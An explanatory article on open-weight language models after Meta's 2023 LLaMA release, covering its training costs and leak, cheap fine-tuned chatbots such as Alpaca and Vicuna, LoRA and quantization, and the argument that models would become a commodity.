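# Open-weight model releases and the commoditisation of large language models after LLaMA

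## What is an open-weight model, and what did LLaMA change?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and people who have them can run the model on their own computers and alter it without asking the developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights private, and outsiders send requests to a service that the developer runs or authorises. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI introduced in 2020, is closed.

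LLaMA is a family of four language models that Meta offered to researchers in February 2023. About a week later, somebody posted the weights on a public forum. People were soon running the models on laptops and turning them into chatbots for a few hundred dollars. Many observers concluded that language models would become a commodity, a good that buyers consider the same whoever sells it, so that competition pushes its price towards the cost of supply. Rickard made that forecast in *Commoditization of Large Language Models*, a blog post written just after the release. The argument starts from what weights are and what a person can do with a copy of them.

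### Weights, tokens and the two stages of training

A language model handles text in pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model computes how likely each possible token is to come next, and the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The calculation is a long series of multiplications and additions, and the weights are the numbers the computer multiplies by. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections in a network, which training adjusts when the model makes mistakes. On disk, a model is little more than a list of these weights and a short program that runs the calculation, so people can copy it as easily as a video file.

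Developers train a model in stages. They first train it to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because lists of questions also occur in its training text. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a much smaller set of examples, often instructions paired with good replies. The first stage takes weeks or months on very large numbers of chips, while fine-tuning needs far less computing. Anyone who downloads a set of weights therefore gets the results of the first stage for free and has to pay only for fine-tuning.

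Running a trained model is called inference. A model with LLaMA's design uses every weight to produce each token, so doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the computation needed per token.

### Three things that people call "open"

Writers on AI use "open" to mean that a model has downloadable weights, a permissive licence, or published training data and code. A model can have any of these without the others. For example, *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) points out that anyone can download OpenAI's gpt-oss models under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that allows commercial use, but that OpenAI has not published how it trained them. The makers of BLOOM, a 2022 model from an international research collaboration, published its weights, data and code, but its licence restricts what users may do.

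| Model | Weights | Licence | Training data and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA (2023) | Approved researchers only, until the leak | Non-commercial | Data sources described; no training code |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Anyone can download them | Permissive | Unpublished |
| BLOOM (2022) | Anyone can download them | Restricts some uses | Published |
| OLMo | Anyone can download them | Open source terms | Published |

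In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the usual definition of open source software, tried to settle the vocabulary by releasing a definition of open source AI (Open Source Initiative, 2024). It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. To make this possible in practice, the developer must supply the weights, the full code for training and running the model, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

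Few well-known models meet this standard. The Open Source Initiative's FAQ, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, lists the results of a trial by volunteers. Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and Google's T5 passed. BLOOM would probably pass with a different licence. Llama 2, Grok, Phi-2 and Mixtral failed, although the press and some of their developers had called several of them open source.

Other critics objected that the definition lets a developer withhold some of the training data. Schneier, in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*, argues that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative answers that the law often forbids sharing data such as medical records, and that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily go back to its data. Which side is right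 depends on what the user wants to do. Someone can adapt a model by fine-tuning its weights without seeing the data, but cannot get far in checking what went into the model, or in rebuilding it, without the data. The point was still in dispute as of mid-2026, according to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

The weights and licence matter most for the commodity argument. A company with the weights can run a model and sell its output, if the licence allows it, without knowing anything about the training data. Data and code matter when someone other than the original developer wants to build the next model.

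### Open models before LLaMA

Several language models had public weights before LLaMA. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released GPT-J in 2021 and GPT-NeoX, a model with 20 billion weights, in 2022. In May 2022, Meta researchers released OPT, a family of models intended to reproduce GPT-3. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes models ranging from 125 million weights to 175 billion, the size of GPT-3. Meta released the models up to 66 billion weights publicly and gave researchers the largest on request. BLOOM followed two months later, with 176 billion weights. Its model card, reprinted in *Stronger Together* (2023), describes a model that writes in 46 languages.

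In principle, then, outsiders could already get something like GPT-3. Zhang and colleagues found that OPT roughly matched it on 10 of their tasks and fell short on 3, with erratic results on others. But OPT's size made it hard to run. Developers commonly store each weight in two bytes, so its 175 billion weights fill 350 gigabytes. The A100, the Nvidia chip that most laboratories then used, holds at most 80 gigabytes, so a user needed at least five of them. Willison (2023), in *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment*, put the retail price at $8,000 or more each.

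The open models that fit on modest hardware performed poorly. On MMLU, a common test of four-option multiple-choice questions on subjects from law to physics, guessing scores 25%. GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-NeoX 33.6% and the 30-billion-weight version of OPT 26.1%. Willison, a programmer who had followed these releases, wrote that none of the dozens of open models had been at once easy to run, about as able as GPT-3 and open enough to tinker with.

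### A smaller model, trained for longer

LLaMA filled that gap through a decision about how to use computing power. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind had worked out how to train the best model with a fixed amount of computing, and found that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. BLOOM, for example, was trained on 366 billion tokens, about two per weight. Hoffmann's group recommended closer to twenty per weight, such as 200 billion tokens for a model with 10 billion weights.

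Touvron, Lavril and colleagues (2023) objected in *LLaMA* that this rule considers only the cost of training a model, not the cost of running it. A developer who expects heavy use should train a smaller model for longer than the rule recommends. Training then costs more, but each token of output costs less. They reported that a model with 7 billion weights was still improving after training on a trillion tokens.

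A rough calculation shows the trade. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each training token, and inference takes about two per weight for each token that the model processes. If N is the number of weights, D the training tokens and T the tokens processed in use, the total is about

6 × N × D + 2 × N × T.

If a 7-billion-weight model trained on a trillion tokens were as good as a 10-billion-weight model trained on 200 billion, it would take 3.5 times as much computing to train but 30% less for each token in use. After about 5 trillion tokens of use, the smaller model would have taken less computing in total. Meta paid for LLaMA's extra training, but because it gave the weights away, the saving goes to whoever runs the model.

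The four models did not all follow the policy to the same degree, as their ratios of text to weights show.

| Model | Weights (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Tokens per weight | A100 chip-hours | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 6.7 | 1.0 | 149 | 82,432 | 35.1% |
| LLaMA-13B | 13.0 | 1.0 | 77 | 135,168 | 46.9% |
| LLaMA-33B | 32.5 | 1.4 | 43 | 530,432 | 57.8% |
| LLaMA-65B | 65.2 | 1.4 | 21 | 1,022,362 | 63.4% |

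Meta trained the largest LLaMA model on almost exactly as much data as Hoffmann's rule recommends. It trained the two small models, which hobbyists could use, on far more data than the rule recommends for their size.

All the text came from sources that anyone could obtain. About 82% was web pages from the Common Crawl archive and a filtered version of it. The rest was computer code, Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. Publicly available text is not necessarily free to use. One of the two book collections came from Project Gutenberg, whose books are out of copyright, but the paper describes the other, Books3, only as publicly available. Still, the choice of data showed competitors that they could reach this level without a private store of text.

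The most quoted result was the comparison with GPT-3. LLaMA-13B, with less than a tenth as many weights, beat GPT-3 on MMLU by 46.9% to 43.9%. Of the seven common-sense reasoning tests for which Touvron and colleagues had scores for both models, it won five and narrowly lost two. Its lead was wide on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions (78.1 to 60.5), and narrow on HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a passage (79.2 to 78.9). It also ran on a single V100, a chip one generation older than the A100.

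However, GPT-3 was nearly three years old by then, and OpenAI had released better models. Touvron and colleagues cite a score of 77.4% on MMLU for one of them, code-davinci-002. Their own best score was 68.9%, which they reached by briefly fine-tuning the 65-billion-weight model on instructions. So LLaMA made performance comparable to the closed models of 2020 possible on a single machine, but it was still well behind the closed models of early 2023.

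### What LLaMA cost to train

The paper gives enough detail to estimate the computing time used to train the largest model. Meta used 2,048 A100 chips, each of which processed about 380 tokens a second, for a total of about 778,000 a second. At that rate, 1.4 trillion tokens take 1.8 million seconds, or about 21 days. Multiplying 21 days by 2,048 chips gives roughly a million chip-hours, in line with the 1,022,362 that Touvron and colleagues report.

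Rickard found that cloud companies' prices for renting an A100 at the time ranged from $1.50 an hour at Lambda Labs to $4 at Oracle. At those prices, an outsider would have paid between about $1.5 million and $4 million to repeat the training run. Allowing for a bulk discount, Rickard guessed it would cost $2 million or $3 million, compared with an estimated $12 million for GPT-3.

This is the price of one successful run by people who already knew what to do. Adding the three smaller models brings the total to 1.77 million chip-hours, or $2.7 million to $7.1 million. Touvron and colleagues also estimate that developing the whole family occupied 2,048 chips for about five months, including experiments and failures. That would be some 7.5 million chip-hours, though their electricity figure implies nearer 6 million. At the same rental prices, the project would have cost between $9 million and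 $30 million, before salaries. A well-informed imitator would have needed a few million dollars in 2023, while the larger figure is closer to what Meta spent to work out the method. Someone with a copy of the weights could use the models without paying for their training or development.

### The release and the leak

Meta announced the models on 24 February 2023. According to its *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the licence was non-commercial, and Meta would grant access "on a case-by-case basis" to academics, people in government and civil society, and industrial research laboratories. Meta said these limits were meant to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". It had offered its largest OPT model on almost identically worded terms nine months earlier. Approved applicants received the files themselves, and only the licence barred them from sharing the files.

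Meta's restriction on access lasted a week. A user of the forum 4chan posted a link to a torrent of the weights on Friday 3 March, the date given in Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*. Torrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there is no central copy to delete. The link "quickly proliferated across the internet", according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, which called LLaMA the most powerful language model then available to the public. Someone also proposed adding the link to Meta's page on the code-sharing site GitHub.

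Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the LLaMA leak the first of a major technology firm's proprietary AI model. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson told Vice that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that the company still believed its release strategy "allows us to balance responsibility and openness". Meta was also sending takedown requests, and GitHub notified at least one user that Meta considered the copy an infringement of its rights. *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I. research* (Guzman, 2023) reported that Meta said it would not give up open research.

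The takedowns could make the files harder to find but could not remove copies that people had already saved. Bengio and colleagues list this irreversibility as a basic feature of any release of weights. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst position of all, with a model that remained fairly closed to the general public but was "accessible to every malicious actor that seeks it out".

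US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal doubted that "leak" was the right word. In a June 2023 letter, published by the Office of Senator Josh Hawley as *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse* (2023), they argued that Meta should have known the model would spread because it had so few protections, and asked how many researchers the company had approved. Their argument is persuasive, since many people at many institutions had the file and any one of them could have shared it.

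By then people had long been using the weights. On 10 March the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a program for running LLaMA on an ordinary Apple laptop. It stores each weight in four bits instead of the usual sixteen, which loses some precision but shrinks the 13-billion-weight model from about 26 gigabytes to just under 8. Willison had it working the next morning. Two days after that, another enthusiast ran the smallest model on a mobile phone, at 26 seconds per token.

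Meta's licence still ruled out commercial products, so Willison expected LLaMA to serve mainly as proof that such models could run on home computers. LLaMA was also a base model, which had not been trained to hold a conversation. On 13 March a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that they had fine-tuned to follow instructions.

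## How was LLaMA turned into cheap chatbots?

The Stanford group spent less than $600 turning the smallest LLaMA model into a chatbot. Others soon found ways to do the training on a single gaming card and to fit the model on a laptop. Anyone with a copy of the weights could use these methods. However, early tests made the resulting chatbots look closer in quality to OpenAI's than they were.

As a base model, LLaMA was awkward to use. To get a poem about pandas, for example, a user had to type "Here is a poem about pandas:" and let the model continue the text, rather than ask for one (Willison, 2023, *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*).

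### Alpaca: 52,000 examples from a stronger model

Fine-tuning on instructions and replies removes this problem. For each example, the software calculates the probability the model gives to each token of the reply, then adjusts the weights slightly to make those tokens more likely. The resulting model favours "completions that follow instructions over those that do not", as Tatsunori Hashimoto, a Stanford professor on the Alpaca team, put it in The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023).

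OpenAI had employed people to write such examples. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues describe a cheaper method, adapted from an earlier one called self-instruct. They started with 175 pairs of instructions and replies that people had written for the earlier project, then used text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model that already followed instructions, to generate the rest.

In each request, the group asked text-davinci-003 for a list of 20 varied tasks and supplied three of the 175 examples, chosen at random, as the first three entries. The model continued the list, writing both the instructions and the replies. The request required instructions of one or two sentences, replies under 100 words, and tasks that a text model could do, which excluded setting a reminder, for example. The group repeated this until they had 52,000 different examples. OpenAI charged them less than $500, or about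 one cent per example.

Fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on the examples then took three hours on eight A100 chips and cost less than $100. The group published the data and the training code, and asked Meta for permission to release the weights.

Alpaca's developers barred commercial use of the model. LLaMA's licence required this, and OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models. The developers also said that they had not designed adequate safety measures. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI alignment, told The Stanford Daily that enforcing OpenAI's restriction in court was "a legal prospect that's never been tested".

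### How good was Alpaca?

The five student authors tested Alpaca themselves. They compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 on everyday requests from the self-instruct project, such as writing emails and social media posts, without knowing which model had written which answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

This is weak evidence that the models were equally good. With only 179 comparisons, Alpaca's true share of wins could plausibly have been anywhere from 43% to 58%. The judges had also built one of the two models, and the requests were easy. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), which introduced a later LLaMA chatbot, noted that the best chatbots could all answer them well, making it hard for people to see differences.

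Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their test might be too small and narrow. They also reported that Alpaca often made things up, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, though the city had not been the capital for decades.

The group put a demo of Alpaca online, with a filter for harmful content and a hidden statistical watermark to help others recognise its output. They closed the demo on 21 March, eight days after announcing the model, citing hosting costs and inadequate filters. The closure had little effect on what other people could do, because the data and code stayed public. The Stanford Daily reported that more than 2,400 users had copied the code by 2 April.

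### Vicuna: conversations that users had already shared

LMSYS, a group of students and academics from five universities, announced Vicuna on 30 March. They collected about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people posted their exchanges with ChatGPT, and so did not have to pay to generate examples. These conversations were longer and more varied than Alpaca's single questions and answers. To fit them, the group raised the maximum length of text in training from 512 tokens to 2,048.

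Fine-tuning LLaMA-13B took one day on eight A100s and cost about $300. The 7B version cost about $140. These prices relied on spot instances, spare machines that cloud companies rent out at a discount and can take back at any time. The group estimated that without them, the 13B model would have cost about $1,000 and the 7B about $500. They published the 13B weights for non-commercial use but kept the conversations private.

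The timeline in a leaked internal Google memo, published by Patel and Ahmad (2023) in *Google "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI"*, places Vicuna on 19 March, six days after Alpaca. The real interval was 17 days. The timeline also gives 18 March as the date LLaMA first ran at a practical speed on a MacBook, a week after Willison recorded doing this in *Running LLaMA 7B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro with llama.cpp* (2023).

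Vicuna became famous for the claim in its announcement that it had reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. To get this figure, LMSYS wrote 80 questions with the help of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released two weeks before. They then gave GPT-4 pairs of answers from different chatbots and had it score each answer out of ten. Vicuna's total was 638 points, 92% of ChatGPT's 693.

| Opponent | Opponent's score | Vicuna's score |
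|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B | 513 | 694 |
| Alpaca-13B | 583 | 704 |
| Bard (Google) | 664 | 655.5 |
| ChatGPT | 693 | 638 |

The percentage is misleading because even poor answers earned a lot of points. LLaMA-13B, without fine-tuning, scored 74% of Vicuna's total, yet GPT-4 preferred Vicuna's answer on more than 90% of the questions. Against ChatGPT, Vicuna did at least as well on 45% of the questions. Vicuna's total also varied from 638 to 704 on the same questions, depending on which model it was compared with.

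LMSYS called the comparison "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging mathematics and code. They later tested the method more carefully, and *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) reports that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. That agreement is reassuring only if people can tell good answers from bad ones. Language models have since become common judges of other models, although *FairJudge* (2026) still lists their robustness as an open problem.

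### LoRA: training a small addition to the model

Alpaca and Vicuna each needed eight data-centre chips, partly because fine-tuning takes much more memory than running a model. The training software has to store the weights, plus running figures on how to adjust each weight it changes. A technique called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this extra storage. Hu, Shen and colleagues developed it at Microsoft for GPT-3 and described it in *LoRA* (2021), two years before LLaMA.

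Most of a language model's weights sit in large square or rectangular tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose that W is one of these, with d rows and d columns. Ordinary fine-tuning can change all d × d numbers. LoRA leaves W as it is and adds a correction, written as the product of two thin matrices:

new W = W + BA

Here B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns, where r is a small number called the rank. Multiplying B by A gives a d by d matrix, so the correction can affect every entry of W, but the software only has to train the numbers in B and A. B starts as all zeros, so the correction is zero and training begins from the original model.

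LoRA reduces the number of values that have to be trained. In LLaMA-7B, d is 4,096, so a square matrix of that size contains about 16.8 million numbers. With r = 8, B and A together contain 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. Applying LoRA to two matrices in each of the model's 32 layers means training 64 × 65,536, or about 4.2 million numbers, equal to about 0.06% of the model's 6.7 billion weights.

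The low rank that makes this saving possible also restricts the changes that training can make, because every row of BA is a mixture of the same r rows of A. Hu and colleagues guessed that adapting a model to a new task needs only a low-rank change, and their experiments supported this. On GPT-3, where d is 12,288, a rank of one or two was enough for the tasks they tried.

The LoRA paper reported that the method cut the memory needed to fine-tune GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, little more than the weights themselves occupy. If the same proportions hold for LLaMA-7B, fine-tuning would take about 46 gigabytes without LoRA and a little over 13 with it. The RTX 4090, Nvidia's best gaming card at the time, has 24 gigabytes, which would be enough only with LoRA.

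On the day Stanford announced Alpaca, Eric Wang, a recent Stanford graduate, began publishing code to reproduce it with LoRA. Training took less than five hours on one RTX 4090, according to the project's page, *Instruct-tune LLaMA on consumer hardware* (2023). The page's example uses the settings above, rank 8 on two matrices per layer. A later version, which Wang published under the username tloen (*alpaca-lora-7b*), used rank 16 on four matrices per layer. That meant training about 16.8 million numbers, as many as there are in one of the model's 4,096 by 4,096 matrices.

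People could share these additions separately from the model. At two bytes per number, 4.2 million numbers take up about 8 megabytes, no more than a few photographs do. An addition is useless without LLaMA itself, so the Google memo's author was at best half right to think that sharing the additions separately made them independent of Meta's licence.

LoRA is still widely used, and researchers now understand its limits better. Schulman and colleagues found in 2025 that it can match full fine-tuning with about two-thirds of the computing if the settings are right, according to Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret*. Wang's settings were not ideal, because both versions changed only the matrices in the model's attention mechanism, which relates each token to earlier ones. Thinking Machines' *lora primer* advises that this works less well than changing all the matrices, even with the same number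 of trained weights. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2025) also found, in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, that the two methods leave weight matrices with very different structures.

### Quantization: fitting the model on a laptop

To run a model at a reasonable speed, a computer has to hold all of its weights in memory. At the usual 16 bits per weight, LLaMA-7B's 6.7 billion weights take up 13.4 gigabytes, more than many laptops had free. Gerganov's llama.cpp cut this to about 3.4 gigabytes by storing each weight in four bits, a technique called quantization.

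Four bits can represent only 16 values, and a single set of 16 would be far too coarse for the whole model. Programs therefore divide the weights into small blocks and store a scale for each block. llama.cpp's basic format uses blocks of 32 weights and stores each weight as a whole number from −8 to 7, which the program multiplies by the block's scale to recover roughly the original value. The 16-bit scale adds half a bit per weight, so the file uses 4.5 bits per weight instead of 4.

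The first version of Gerganov's program was "hacked in an evening", according to its description in llama.cpp (2023). Meta's code had required Nvidia chips, but Gerganov's ran on a computer's ordinary processor and needed no other software. As Willison (2026) later pointed out, this meant LLaMA could run on a much wider range of machines. Volunteers soon improved the program. One of them, Justine (2023), reported in early April that a change to how it read the model file let it load LLaMA 100 times faster, using half the memory.

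At first nobody knew how much quantization degraded the model. An early version of llama.cpp's instructions, *Inference of Facebook's LLaMA model in pure C/C++*, said so. The Alpaca test didn't answer the question either because, as Willison noted at the time, the students had probably used the 16-bit model, while people ran a lower-precision version on their laptops.

Later tests using perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, showed that the damage was small. A perplexity of 6 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

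| Model and precision | File size | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, 16 bits | 13.0 GB | 5.91 |
| LLaMA-7B, 4 bits | 3.5 GB | 6.16 |
| LLaMA-13B, 16 bits | 25.0 GB | 5.25 |
| LLaMA-13B, 4 bits | 6.8 GB | 5.39 |

These figures come from llama.cpp's *quantize*. Going from 16 bits to 4 raised the 7B model's perplexity by about 4%. It also cut the time per token from 127 milliseconds to 55 on one test machine, because the processor had less data to fetch from memory. The more useful result for someone with a small computer is that the 13B model at four bits predicted text better than the 7B model at 16 bits, in a file about half the size. Even LLaMA-65B shrank to 38.5 gigabytes, which fits in the 64 gigabytes of memory on Willison's laptop.

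Perplexity is an average, so it does not show whether quantization harms a particular ability, such as arithmetic. But the measurements support the hobbyists' main claim that a home computer could run something very close to the model Meta had trained.

### Copies of the style, not the knowledge

By April 2023 several groups had reported that LLaMA chatbots came close to ChatGPT. According to the timeline in the Google memo, people who compared ChatGPT with Koala, a chatbot from the University of California, Berkeley, preferred Koala or had no preference more than half the time. Koala's seven developers and another colleague then examined such results and concluded, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), that they did not show the chatbots were close to ChatGPT.

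"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" fine-tuned three base models on ChatGPT's output: LLaMA-7B, LLaMA-13B and the much weaker GPT-2, with 1.5 billion weights. Most of the examples were conversations from ShareGPT, and the rest were answers from a research collection and exchanges that people had posted on Discord, a chat service. The training sets ranged from 300,000 to 150 million tokens. About 70 paid crowd workers compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 new requests, without knowing which was which.

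The crowd workers rated about 70% of the best model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better, which agreed with the earlier reports. But Gudibande and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ChatGPT's conversations did not improve the models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and programming, and that adding more conversations did not help. Scores fell on Natural Questions, a test of facts that people look up in a search engine.

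| Model | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on ChatGPT conversations | Fine-tuned on similar factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA-13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

ChatGPT scored 31 on the same test.

The models had learned ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered a request with a list, untuned LLaMA also did so 13% of the time. After fine-tuning on 150 million tokens, it did so 81% of the time, almost as often as a second answer from ChatGPT itself (83%). The share of answers in an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. In one example, a user asked how one machine-learning method improves on another. ChatGPT and the imitation model both gave an introduction, a list of differences and a summary, but ChatGPT's list was mostly right and the imitation model's was entirely wrong.

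The crowd workers were not experts, and confident, tidy answers looked correct to them. GPT-4 showed the same pattern when the researchers used it as a judge, though it favoured ChatGPT slightly more. This weakens the case for Vicuna in particular, because its 92% came entirely from GPT-4's scores. The researchers also excluded programming requests, where errors are easy to expose, from the human comparison because crowd workers could not check the answers reliably.

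Their explanation is that a model gets nearly all its knowledge from the first stage of training, and a small amount of fine-tuning mostly changes how it presents what it already knows. This is plausible because even 150 million tokens of fine-tuning data is only 0.015% of the trillion tokens on which Meta trained LLaMA-13B. Fine-tuning on answers that go beyond the model's knowledge may even do harm by training it to guess. Larger base models, by contrast, scored steadily higher.

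Copying did work when the target was narrow. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers of the same type as the test, and fine-tuned on those instead. LLaMA-13B's score rose from 20 to 27 (last column of the table), which closed about two-thirds of its gap to ChatGPT. A company that needs a model for one well-defined job could therefore get much closer to ChatGPT than a company that wants a general assistant. The models also picked up some of ChatGPT's caution and produced less toxic text than the base models.

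These results apply to the methods of early 2023. The researchers used small base models and simple fine-tuning, and they said better ways of collecting examples might achieve more. They also could not rule out that ChatGPT had been trained on some of the test questions, which would exaggerate its lead. Developers have since used distillation (training one model on the output of a stronger one) on a far larger scale and with far better base models.

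### What was cheap and what was not

The projects' computing bills show where the savings came from.

| Model | Starting point | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | Nothing | 82,432 A100-hours |
| Alpaca | LLaMA-7B | 24 A100-hours |
| Alpaca-LoRA | LLaMA-7B | Under 5 hours on one RTX 4090 |
| Vicuna-13B | LLaMA-13B | About 192 A100-hours |

Adapting a model was cheap, but the well-known figures of $300 and $600 leave out the high cost of making a model worth adapting. They also leave out OpenAI's spending on the models that generated the examples. Within weeks of releasing Alpaca, Hashimoto told The Stanford Daily that much of its performance came from LLaMA, so "the base language model is still a key bottleneck", and that the project would not change the balance between the companies that build such models.

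Gudibande and colleagues also argued that a company that trains a much stronger base model than anyone else can keep its lead, because imitators cannot copy its abilities cheaply. They saw more risk for a company that fine-tunes a widely available model on private examples, because a rival can start from the same model and imitate the result.

Most developers now build on an existing model, as Alpaca's did. MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) advises anyone building an application to start from one of the many capable open models, since they don't need to train one from scratch. That advice depends on somebody continuing to train strong base models and give the weights away.

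## Why would open weights make language models a commodity?

Wheat is a standard example of a commodity. A miller does not care which farm grew a tonne of a given grade, so a farmer who asks for more than the going price sells nothing. Sellers of identical goods undercut one another until the price is close to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. For a language model, that is mainly the cost of the computing needed to produce more tokens. Marginal cost excludes training, which the developer has already paid for regardless of how many more tokens it sells.

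The developer of a closed model has to charge more than marginal cost to recover what it spent on training. A host is a company that runs models on its own computers and sells the output. If it uses weights someone else has given away, it avoids the training expense and can profit by charging only slightly more than its computing costs.

### The premises of the argument

People who expect models to become a commodity conclude that hosts will end up setting the price for everyone. Their argument has four premises:

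1. Capable weights are free to obtain.
2. Adapting them to a particular use is cheap.
3. Any host can run them and sell the output.
4. Buyers consider the results interchangeable with those of closed models.

If all four are true, the developer of a closed model cannot charge much more than a host does. Prices fall towards marginal cost, and profit moves to whatever is still scarce, such as chips, good applications or an established customer base.

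Rickard made this case before LLaMA existed. In July 2022, Rickard pointed out that OpenAI had trained GPT-3 mostly on text anyone could collect, including 410 billion tokens from Common Crawl, and that free models such as GPT-J were already available. The next month, *The Commoditization of Large Language Models* (Rickard, 2022) added the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights that had cost less than $600,000 to train. OpenAI's rival, DALL-E, still gave better results, but neither developer had private data, so Rickard expected the quality of such models to converge.

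LLaMA showed that people could get capable weights and adapt them cheaply, but its licence barred companies from selling the output. Later releases removed that obstacle. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, a model that reasons step by step before answering, under a licence that allowed almost any use. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) points out that because no single seller controlled R1, the cost of renting chips limited what anyone could charge for running it.

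The premise about buyers is the hardest to establish. Rickard argued that customers could easily switch suppliers, citing GooseAI, a host that sold the output of GPT-NeoX. A programmer could move an application there from OpenAI by changing one line of code. CACM's *The Commoditization of LLMs* adds that people query every model in ordinary English, so they have little to relearn when they switch.

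In practice, switching models takes somewhat more work. Rickard conceded that a prompt written for one model might not suit another, and *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that developers use different formats for letting their models operate other software, so programmers have to adapt that part of an application. The larger problem is that easy switching does not make two models equally good. It also helps buyers leave a cheap model for a better one.

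### The "no moat" memo

The best-known statement of the argument is the leaked Google memo "We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI", which the research firm SemiAnalysis published on 4 May 2023. *A senior Google engineer just referenced Warren Buffett’s decades-old economic moat theory* (Daniel, 2023) names Luke Sernau as the memo's author and reports that it had circulated inside Google since early April. The investor Warren Buffett uses "moat" for anything that protects a company's profits from competitors, such as a patent, a famous brand or the lower costs that come with size.

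Sernau wrote that Google had "no secret sauce". Its researchers regularly left for other companies and took their knowledge with them, while outside groups built on one another's published work faster than Google could alone. Sernau also argued that customers would not pay for a model with usage restrictions if they could get an unrestricted one of similar quality for free.

The memo's most original claim was that giant models were slowing Google down. In the text that Patel and Ahmad published, Sernau put the cost of a LoRA update at about $100 and noted that people could stack such updates. One group might teach a model to follow instructions, and another could then add dialogue or tool use. Each update has a low rank, but their sum can have a higher one, so ten updates of rank 8 can add up to one of rank 80. A company that trains a new model from scratch throws these improvements away.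 Sernau therefore expected many quick updates to small models to outweigh a head start in size. He wrote that outsiders were doing things with $100 and 13 billion weights that Google struggled to do with $10 million and 540 billion weights.

In the memo, Sernau cited image generation as a precedent. Stable Diffusion's published weights had led to marketplaces, interfaces and product integrations that DALL-E never got. Sernau advised Google to publish the weights of some small models. He called Meta the "one clear winner", because outsiders were improving Meta's design for free and Meta could put their work straight into its products.

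The claim about paying customers is sound, but it applies only if the free model is about as good as the paid one. Sernau's evidence for that was weak. The memo described the best open models as "largely indistinguishable from ChatGPT", and its timeline ends with a comparison in which people preferred Open Assistant, a volunteer project, 48.3% of the time and ChatGPT 51.7%. The findings of Gudibande and colleagues cast doubt on that comparison, since people may have favoured style. They also cast doubt on the hope that a series of $100 updates could make up for a much weaker base model.

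### Replies from Google and SemiAnalysis

In *Inside Google's big AI shuffle*, a July 2023 interview with the journalist Nilay Patel, Google DeepMind head Demis Hassabis said that the memo was real, that he had not read it in detail and that he disagreed with its conclusions. He disagreed mainly because he believed Google and DeepMind had produced most of the breakthroughs behind modern AI and would produce the next ones too. "I would bet on us," he said. He also worried that malicious people without the skill to build a powerful system could still adapt a released one.

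Hassabis was defending his own company, and his answer deals with only part of Sernau's argument. Sernau argued that others soon had Google's inventions too, and did not deny that Google had made them. Hassabis himself mentioned that Google had published the transformer, the design that both ChatGPT and LLaMA use. Inventing things protects a company's profits only if it stays ahead long enough to earn something from each advance.

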